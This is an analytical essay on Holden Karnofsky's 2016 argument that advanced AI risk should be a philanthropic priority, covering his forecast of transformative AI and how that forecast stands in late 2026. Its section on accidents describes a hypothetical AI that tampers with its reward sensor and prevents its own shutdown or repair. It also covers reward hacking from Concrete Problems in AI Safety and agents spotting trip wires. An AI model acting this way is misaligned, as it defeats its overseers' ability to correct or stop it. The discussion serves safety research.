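# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 case for making advanced AI risk a philanthropic priority

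## The funder, the post and how Karnofsky came to write it

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky published a long blog post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, arguing that reducing the dangers of future AI was an outstanding cause for a large donor. Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a San Francisco organisation that studied possible causes and recommended grants, and the post announced that AI would be one of its major priorities that year. He knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk. Karnofsky had been sceptical for years. In 2012 he had told donors that withholding money from the charity most closely associated with AI risk would probably serve its mission better than giving.

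The Project grew out of GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell joined with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, to look for other kinds of giving opportunities. The partners called the venture GiveWell Labs until August 2014, according to the EA Forum, and then the Open Philanthropy Project. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna, so the causes that Karnofsky and his colleagues chose to study strongly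 influenced where the money went.

### How the funder chose its causes

Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* lists three tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and how much good a major breakthrough could do. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, particularly other large philanthropists. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. The staff looked for causes that were strong on some combination of these, so they could still choose a cause with a middling result on one test. That mattered for AI, which Karnofsky rated extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and only "reasonable" on tractability.

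The other half of the method is hits-based giving, which Karnofsky had described a month earlier, on 4 April 2016, in *Hits-based giving*. It means funding projects that will probably fail, because a few very large successes could make up for all the failures. In the full text on the Open Philanthropy website, he compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

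Karnofsky used historical examples as evidence that real philanthropy works like this. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias, since these cases are famous because they succeeded. But he argued that there had never been many philanthropists giving on that scale, so the successes could not be a lucky few from an enormous pool. This partly answers the objection, but it leaves open how many failures each of those donors had.

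The part of the essay that matters more for the AI post lists things the funder would not insist on. It would not require strong evidence before making a grant, since evidence tends to exist where others have already spent money, not in neglected areas. It would not defer to expert opinion, expect to justify every decision fully in writing, or go to great lengths to avoid taking advice from a circle of like-minded friends. The AI decision would depend on all of these allowances at once. Karnofsky did set some limits. He would count it a bad sign if no experts at all agreed, and he wanted staff to seek out the best counterarguments and consider how much damage a misguided project could do. But he accepted that outsiders would often see such a funder as overconfident and underinformed, and that they might sometimes be right.

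### From sceptic to advocate

Karnofsky first heard of AI risk in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. They told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky worried that there was no guarantee a very powerful AI system would have goals that fit human values. The problem of how to give it such goals is now called the value alignment problem.

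In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account from September 2016, Karnofsky recalled that he could follow the logic but held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He supposed that experts had good counterarguments and were not bothering to write them down. In June 2010 he told readers of the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides that deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong place to donate.

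Two years later he set out his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The Institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that switching on an all-powerful system built to such a theory would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the Institute's picture of the future was too specific, because narrower AI systems might first change the world so much that any theory prepared in advance would be useless.

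His best-known objection was that the Institute had overlooked a difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. Both kinds calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user can reject it, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user. He argued that if very powerful AI could work this way, it would be much safer than an agent and could help people work out how to make agents safe, which would make the Institute's early theorising redundant. He expected tools to be the normal case because nearly all existing software seemed to him to work like that.

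The question was reasonable in 2012, but the argument had weak points even then. Plenty of software already acted on its own, such as trading programs that place orders faster than a person could approve them. A human check also helps only if the person can understand the recommendation, which is easy for a route across town and much harder for a new drug design.

The rest of the critique concerned the Institute as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, seemed to resist measurable tests of its abilities, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, generally accepted the complaints about past competence. Karnofsky also rejected an argument he often heard from supporters, that the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging",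 reasoning in which a large enough prize can justify acting on any probability, however tiny. He objected more to this charity and its case than to the subject, and the same post called the reduction of extinction-level risks a promising area for philanthropy.

Over the next three years, Karnofsky saw rough evidence against the belief that experts had a strong rebuttal they had not voiced. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the Institute's concerns or feared looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to Karnofsky close to the Institute's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it received a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart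 Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument similar to his own about tools and agents. Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute, finally convinced him that experts had no such rebuttal.

Developments in the technology also influenced him. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward, seemed to him an easier way to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect, which undermined the hope that a tool could explain its reasoning for a person to judge.

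GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August, was the funder's first formal look at the cause. It was a "shallow investigation", the staff's term for a quick survey based on background reading and conversations with a few experts. The staff found a field with one large recent gift, $10 million from Musk, and two established institutes with about $1 million a year each. They still thought that powerful tools might arrive before powerful agents. In the version that Open Philanthropy keeps online, they concluded that great uncertainty, plausible danger and very high stakes together favoured preparation.

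One piece of reasoning in that document is hard to accept, because the staff found grounds for concern in an open letter whatever its signatories believed. Prominent researchers had signed the letter, which called for work to make AI robust and beneficial, but it was unclear how many of them shared Bostrom's fear of losing control of advanced systems. The staff wrote that if the signatories did share it, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, the staff took their signatures as a sign that well-placed people had failed to engage with the question, which was also a reason for concern.

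### No field of experts

By the time of *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, the published summary of his September 2016 account, Karnofsky explained the experts' silence differently. He now believed that no academic discipline or other established field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The questions were partly technical and partly social. They were not related to any recognisable near-term problem, and no branch of computer science had a natural reason to study them. A successful machine learning researcher might never have had a reason to think about them, so a donor could infer very little from a lack of endorsements.

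This seems right as an account of 2016, and Karnofsky could point to a prediction of his own that had failed. The drawback is that a funder who stops treating experts' silence as evidence has to rely on whoever has thought hardest about the question. In this case those people were Bostrom, the Institute's staff and others in or near effective altruism, most of whom had come to the subject because it worried them. Karnofsky knew this. He lived with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though he thought a minor one, in changing his mind.

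Before publishing the May post, Karnofsky and his colleagues sought outside views by asking 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for a conversation. They made a particular effort to find critics, and 25 researchers had agreed to talk by the time the post was published. Most seemed generally supportive, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But most had also given the subject little thought, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were good evidence that working researchers did not find the plan absurd, but not of much more than that.

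All this reflected a more general change in Karnofsky's thinking. When he was younger, he believed that good ideas come almost entirely from trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting. Reading history weakened that belief. He was struck by Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who reasoned from simple premises that slavery should be abolished and women should have equal rights, long before most people accepted either idea. Karnofsky still thought feedback very valuable, but he had become willing to act on a careful argument that nobody could test for decades.

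### What he meant by "transformative AI"

The May post depends on the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky had introduced in a companion piece on 6 May, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition to make forecasts easier to judge.

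Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than those already in use. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and artificial general intelligence usually meant a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. An AI system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, while remaining poor at most other things. It would meet neither definition, yet it could change the world and bring dangers of its own. The broader term suited Karnofsky's forecast because it allowed for many routes to transformative AI, not all of which required copying all, or even most, of what a human brain does. It also let him set aside whether a machine could be conscious.

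Defining transformative AI by its effects has drawbacks. Nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until the transition is well under way. Anything that does qualify is enormously important by definition, which leaves people to dispute how likely it is and how much harm it might do. Readers could also easily take the phrase to mean something smaller, and Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind. Still, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the term as gaining traction among scholars, and objects to the older terms because they direct most of the concern to systems that are human-like or very general.

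### The argument and the decision

Reduced to its steps, the case in the May post runs as follows.

1. There is a real chance, at least 10%, that somebody will develop transformative AI within 20 years.
2. Its effects would probably be good on the whole, but misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe.
3. For a funder who goes by expected value, stakes of that size make the cause exceptionally important, even after a heavy discount for the chance that nothing of the kind happens in time.
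4. Few people were working to reduce these risks, and hardly any large philanthropists were paying them to.
5. Useful work could begin at once, and even if particular projects came to nothing, the money would help to build up a community of people who understood the problem.
6. The Open Philanthropy Project should therefore make the cause a priority now, while there were still few grants ready to make.

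With the first step, Karnofsky also answered his own earlier concern about Pascal's Mugging. The one-in-ten chance he had reached after a long investigation was far larger than the minute probabilities that problem involves. He gave no such number for the second step, so readers cannot calculate an expected value from the post, and the ranking in the third step depends on judgement. He had the most doubts about the fifth step. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, and he granted that work on a technology perhaps more than a century away could easily be futile.

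Karnofsky announced that the Project would place a larger "bet" on AI in 2016 than on any other focus area, measured in senior staff time, "not necessarily in terms of funding". He was unsure that the staff would find any very large grants that year. Their time was scarcer than the donors' money, and he normally preferred causes that needed little staff time and had "shovel-ready" grants waiting. AI met neither condition, but he thought the case strong enough to override the preference. He hoped that a year of talking to researchers and working through the technical questions would leave the Project much better placed to give well later. He also feared that a careless funder could do harm, for instance by encouraging alarmist press coverage, which was another reason to put in staff time before making grants.

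The commitment was provisional, and in about a year the staff would formally review their progress and reconsider how to divide their time. Much of the urgency came from the 20-year window, which Karnofsky regarded as short for a philanthropist because new fields take so long to grow. He wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within that window was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a less pressing one.

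## The forecast: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036

Karnofsky gave the forecast behind that urgency in the companion piece of 6 May, where he put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Both numbers are lower bounds, so someone who put the probability at 12% could have agreed with him, as could someone who thought transformative AI nearly certain by 2036.

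His detailed definition gave three conditions, and AI would count as transformative if it met any one of them:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would have to do, unaided, to develop some other technology, and people ultimately credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages.
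- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition concerns only what AI can do, so AI could meet it while most workplaces carried on as before. The conditions about science and about AI-centred technology depend on a transition that people might recognise only decades later. Open Philanthropy said in a later note that its staff did not necessarily expect the full impact within the next few decades, but thought AI might have more or less "locked in" the change by then, much as the industrial revolution may have become unstoppable by 1810.

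### What the estimate rested on

Karnofsky started with expert surveys because he thought readers would expect them to be the best evidence, and then explained why he gave them little weight. In the one he found most useful, published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI able to do most jobs at least as well as an average worker. For the 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years his forecast covered. High-level machine intelligence is also, for the most part, harder to achieve than transformative AI.

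His main complaint was that the researchers had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He thought their dates could be too early, because people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, or too late, because they might be projecting the past pace of a small field onto one that was rapidly gaining people and money. He also looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Computers might already have reached that point, but he thought it was a poor guide to what AI would be able to do.

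Karnofsky gave more weight to progress in deep learning. In the ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained person's 5.1%. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another system learned to play many Atari games about as well as people do, without being tuned for each game.

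Karnofsky cared about these results mainly because they came from the same general approach. Many people he spoke to assumed that each intellectual skill would need its own algorithm, in which case building a machine scientist would take a very long series of separate inventions. The results made it more plausible that a few methods would work across a huge range of tasks. He thought deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, might be enough.

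Karnofsky relied most on a document he did not publish. Three early-career machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI could not yet reproduce. Three more researchers joined them after a meeting at the Project's offices. The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Together, the group's estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

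This evidence is odd because it consists largely of not finding an obstacle. Karnofsky contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some separated by slow experiments and regulatory approval. But people can list the steps in making meat partly because they know what the finished product is. Nobody in 2016 knew what a machine scientist would consist of, and Karnofsky granted that the group might have missed many problems. He also worried that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and hold back the whole field. Later progress favoured the forecast, as large language models acquired much of their ability in roughly this way, by predicting the next word in ordinary text.

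### Whether anyone else could check it

Karnofsky argued that his investigation could have led him to a probability well below 10%, if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied or his advisers had given lower estimates. This was his reply to a possible objection that the 10% figure only disguised ignorance, and that he was now committing the Pascal's Mugging he had complained of in 2012. He agreed that failing to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high.

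He also gave 5% or less to some claims that might look about as likely as transformative AI to someone who had not investigated them. One was that meat grown from stem cells would compete with traditional meat within 20 years. Another was that a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as Gleevec, a leukaemia treatment, would reach the market in that time. So he was not giving 10% to everything he couldn't rule out. This seems a good answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging, though it does not show that 10% was the right number.

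Readers would have had more difficulty checking the estimate for themselves. The surveys and trends were public, but Karnofsky said these would not justify his view on their own. He could think of only two ways for an outsider to reach his conclusions about the open problems, which were to become a technical expert or to build close relationships with some. His own advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. In his May post on the philanthropic case, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his main reservations.

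Karnofsky's chief safeguard was talking with researchers outside his circle. He requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. But the talks were confidential and often short, and he described them as covering his high-level conclusions. He reported few signs that his view was "clearly unreasonable", which is a weak test. A researcher who privately thought the chance was 2% could easily sit through a friendly meeting without calling 10% unreasonable, so the talks could do little to show whether 10% was a better estimate than 3%.

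Open Philanthropy later published long technical reports, which gave critics more detail to examine. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI system comparable to a human brain. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 18%, with a range from 2% to 45%, and her median date was 2050, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Another report put the chance by 2036 at 8%, based almost entirely on how long people had been trying to build AI and how much effort they had put in.

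In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky drew on this work to estimate the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Outside specialists had reviewed several of the reports, but he still agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. However, he thought there was no time to wait for an expert consensus, and that making the argument better known was the most likely way to attract a refutation.

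*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, multiplied estimates for ten necessary steps and got 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60% to inventing the algorithms and only 16% to running them for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. They also required cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production and no derailment by war or regulation. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Much of the gap between the paper's estimate and Karnofsky's comes from their definitions. The paper's required AI that did nearly all valuable work for what a human would cost and was already in use at scale, while Karnofsky's allowed for much narrower AI.

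### How to score it

Suppose Karnofsky had meant exactly 10%, spread evenly over the 20 years, so that each decade had a 5% chance. Ten years without transformative AI would rule out the first 5%, leaving a chance of 5 in 95, or about 5%, for the second decade. If he had expected two-thirds of the 10% to fall in the second decade, that chance would be about 7%.

A reader might start out evenly divided between Karnofsky's forecast of 10% and a rival's forecast of 1%. If transformative AI has arrived by 2036, Karnofsky will have given that outcome ten times the probability that his rival did, and the reader would become 91% confident in Karnofsky. If it hasn't, Karnofsky will have given that outcome 90% and the rival 99%, so the reader would become only 52% confident in the rival.

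Karnofsky's forecast is therefore hard to prove wrong, as is any forecast that gives a modest probability to an unlikely event. Critics also have to judge his reasoning on other things, especially his guess that a few general methods would achieve a great deal. The evidence supports this guess. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin discussed the sudden arrival of capable AI agents in late 2025. Sceptics had expected such agents to need major new ingredients, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin could see no progress on any of these, and the best explanation he had found for the agents' arrival was that developers had applied more data, computing power and reinforcement learning.

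### The three conditions in December 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest case of AI doing original science. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and by November AI was settling some of the most famous open problems in the field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it an avalanche in the title of an essay that month. Clark (2026) told the International Monetary Fund in October that AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously (*Import AI 477*). But mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory or a factory. Karnofsky's condition requires AI to do all of the scientists' work on a technology that goes on to transform the world, and there is no known example yet.

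AI research is a better place to examine the word "unaided". METR, which measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah later co-founded. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, which leaves outsiders in much the same position as Karnofsky's readers in 2016.

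If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If, for simplicity, these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raised this to roughly ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She called the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

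AI that speeds up people's work tenfold may still depend on them. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) had suggested a stricter test, which AI would pass if progress slowed by less than 25% after the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff. METR studied people working with AI, so its result cannot show whether Anthropic's systems would pass. Karnofsky also specified that AI should develop a technology other than AI, so a company that had fully automated AI research would still have to use its systems to develop something else to meet his definition.

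Among jobs, AI has made the most progress in software. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 80% of its code, and by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such skills were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

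Wiblin gave reasons not to extend these results to work in general. The tasks are cleanly specified, and the usual measure requires only a 50% success rate. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds at half of such tasks overall fails about a third of them on every attempt. AI also did much worse at messier work, such as running a business.

AI clearly does not meet the version of the condition that counts jobs, because most of the world's jobs in 2016 involved some physical work. In November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil was still predicting that robots would be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. AI is closer to meeting the version that counts wages, since well-paid office work makes up a large share of the world's pay, but nobody has shown AI doing half of all paid work by value without help. Slow adoption would not count against AI here. Astral Codex Ten's *My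 AI Opinions* treats the ability to do most knowledge work and the spread of AI through the economy as separate events, and gives regulation as the main reason to expect a long gap between them.

That leaves AI-centred technology as the driver of a transition, and economic growth is an obvious place to look for signs of it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky took seriously the objection that growth should already be speeding up if AI were about to transform the economy. This made him especially sceptical of dates as early as 2036. World output had grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and one of the funder's reports defined "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year.

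Nothing like that had happened by December 2026, and neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons had remade the world economy. The AI companies were growing far faster than the world economy. Wiblin calculated in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but that is only around 0.2% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. However, economic transformations show up late in growth figures, and an economist in 1810 would have seen little sign in them of how much the industrial revolution was about to change.

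### What forecasters now expect

AI had therefore not clearly met any of the conditions, and someone who knew only that would put the chance of transformative AI in the next ten years at about 5%. People who follow the evidence tend to give much higher estimates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Even Erdil's lower estimate was twice Karnofsky's 10% minimum, although it was for a more demanding event and covered little more than two years rather than twenty. Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040.

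Other forecasters have shortened their timelines quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

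Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, disagrees. He expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and make experiments much easier, but not to become dramatically different in kind. This objection is weaker against Karnofsky's forecast than against most recent forecasts, because transformative AI need not be general.

The worry about an echo chamber still applies, because several of these forecasters move in the same circles as the advisers of 2016, and Amodei was one of those advisers. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt that date. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI would probably still need another year or two of continued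 scaling.

But people who expected slower progress have recently been less accurate. Alexander Berger, who now runs the funder and was at first sceptical of its AI work, admitted in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. He added that new models were reaching benchmarks much sooner than most specialists or expert forecasters had predicted.

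Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and his most recent public estimate is conditional and not tied to a date. In July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he judged that AI still could not do research and development as well as a good human team. He gave a 50% chance that AI would advance as much in six to twelve months as it had in the previous several years, once AI systems matched human AI researchers one for one. The doubling that METR estimated 15 months later is well short of that, but it happened while people were still doing part of the work.

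## The risks, and why work on them could begin in 2016

A one-in-ten chance of transformative AI gives a donor reason to act only if the technology could do great harm. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to be good on balance, and in his May post he looked forward to better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. He also supposed that by the time transformative AI was close, many people would be intensely aware of the dangers and working to reduce them. But he worried about what people might do with a far more powerful technology, and about what it might do if they designed it badly. He did not think the AI systems of 2016 posed these risks.

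### Misuse, accidents and lost jobs

Karnofsky divided the dangers into misuse risks, accident risks and a looser group of "other risks".

Karnofsky saw misuse as a danger because AI might speed up the invention of other enormously powerful technologies. If authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers got hold of one, he thought the damage could be nearly limitless and might be permanent. The post does not treat shifts of power as a separate class of risk. Dewey (2017) also counted them as misuse in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as the programme officer in charge of the cause. His example was a government or company that gained a strong lead in AI and used it against most people's interests. This stretches the word "misuse", since such a company might break no law and think it was doing good. The remedies also differ, because keeping a technology away from terrorists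 does not restrain whoever built it.

Karnofsky used "accident" to mean a case in which an AI system causes great harm by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. He thought only certain kinds of transformative AI could cause a catastrophe this way. His rough impression was that the overall likelihood was not high, given the precautions he expected people to take, but that it might be high enough to matter a great deal because the stakes were so large. The people he consulted disagreed widely about the size of the risk, and he said he could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year or so.

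The "other risks" were mainly lost jobs and greater inequality. Karnofsky was less inclined to work on these because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond. He also thought they were less likely to become a global catastrophe and that other people were already giving them somewhat more attention.

Sudden progress could make all of these dangers worse by leaving society less time to prepare. Karnofsky thought this might happen if a few breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses. His forecast relied on much the same possibility, so the evidence that made transformative AI seem near also made sudden progress more plausible.

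### What a one-in-ten chance is worth

Karnofsky argued that the stakes more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". If work on AI has a 10% chance of mattering, its stakes have to be more than ten times as high as those of a cause that is certain to matter for it to be the better choice. At 1%, the probability he was highly confident of, they have to be more than a hundred times as high. That condition is easy to meet when comparing a global catastrophe with an ordinary policy reform. Karnofsky thought the stakes were of a different order from those of any American policy issue the Project had taken on.

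But the comparison leaves out several things a donor needs to know, including how likely transformative AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much of that risk the donor's money can remove. To use made-up numbers, suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and would then have a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people. A grant programme that removed 1% of this risk would save 400,000 lives in expectation.

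If the programme instead has a 55% chance of reducing the danger by 1% and a 45% chance of increasing it by 1%, the expected gain falls to 40,000 lives. If the chances are reversed, there is an expected loss of 40,000 lives. High stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as well as the benefit of a success, so they are of little help to a donor who cannot tell whether the work will reduce the danger or increase it.

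Karnofsky worried that the work could backfire. Publicity could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to the whole subject. His answer was to stay in close touch with the people who knew the field best. Doing so is sensible, but it cannot settle whether the work would do more good than harm.

### How an accident could happen

Karnofsky argues that AI systems that pursue goals could cause accidents. As they become more capable, they are likely to find more effective ways to reach the goals people give them, including ways nobody expected or can easily understand, and some of these could be harmful. Programmers may specify a goal that differs from the one they intend, or a system may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed and that what it learned no longer applies.

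The people in charge might not notice a harmful strategy in time, because it can look like a clever one. A system that does something strange may have found a better method than any person would have, which is what its operators want. Testing may not help much if the bad behaviour appears only in complicated real situations. Proper precautions would therefore take time, and institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might skip them because, as Dewey pointed out, time and money spent on making a system safer are not available for the race.

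Karnofsky gave non-technical readers an example of how reinforcement learning could fail. The company DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games and received the game score as its reward. It could only operate the game's controls, so it had to play better to get more reward.

A future system might be able to do much more, and might have a detailed enough model of the world to infer that its reward comes from a sensor. It could then alter the sensor so that it always reported the maximum. Shutting the system down or repairing the sensor would end the high rewards, so the system would get the most reward by preventing both for as long as possible, even if nobody had programmed it to resist being switched off.

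This is a formally correct solution to the problem the designers set. Tests might not reveal it, because a system that cannot reach the sensor, or doesn't understand what the sensor does, will go on playing the game well. The behavior could appear only after the system's makers gave it more knowledge and used it where mistakes do more harm. Karnofsky saw the research problem as designing a system that pursues a goal in the world, which it can observe only indirectly, instead of the signal that stands in for that goal.

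The example's weak point is its assumption that a system trained with reward will end up seeking the reward itself. Training strengthens behaviour that the system has tried and been rewarded for. A system that has never touched its sensor has never been rewarded for doing so, and might carry on playing. The danger seems greater if training has already rewarded smaller kinds of cheating, because the system may then have learned to look for ways to cheat.

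### Why start so early

Karnofsky had long taken seriously the objection that early technical work would be wasted because AI methods would change too much before transformative AI arrived. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was the forecast. If transformative AI came within 20 years, the scenario that worried him most, work on the methods of 2016 was more likely to be relevant. The objection might still hold if transformative AI took a century, but researchers would then have more time to start again.

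His other reason was that conversations about open technical problems had convinced him there was plenty worth doing, whenever advanced AI might arrive. Solving these problems might prevent accidents directly or lead to techniques that did. Even if it didn't, people who might later work on more advanced systems needed concrete problems to start on.

On 24 June Karnofsky added a link to a new paper with a list of such problems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

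- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks what it may throw away.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
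- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Karnofsky had already mentioned several of these difficulties. The paper added experiments that researchers could run straight away, such as testing whether a simulated agent learned to avoid different obstacles without being told to. For reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent if it exploited them, though they warned that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap. They also thought that mentioning superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and preferred to describe accidents as practical problems with current methods.

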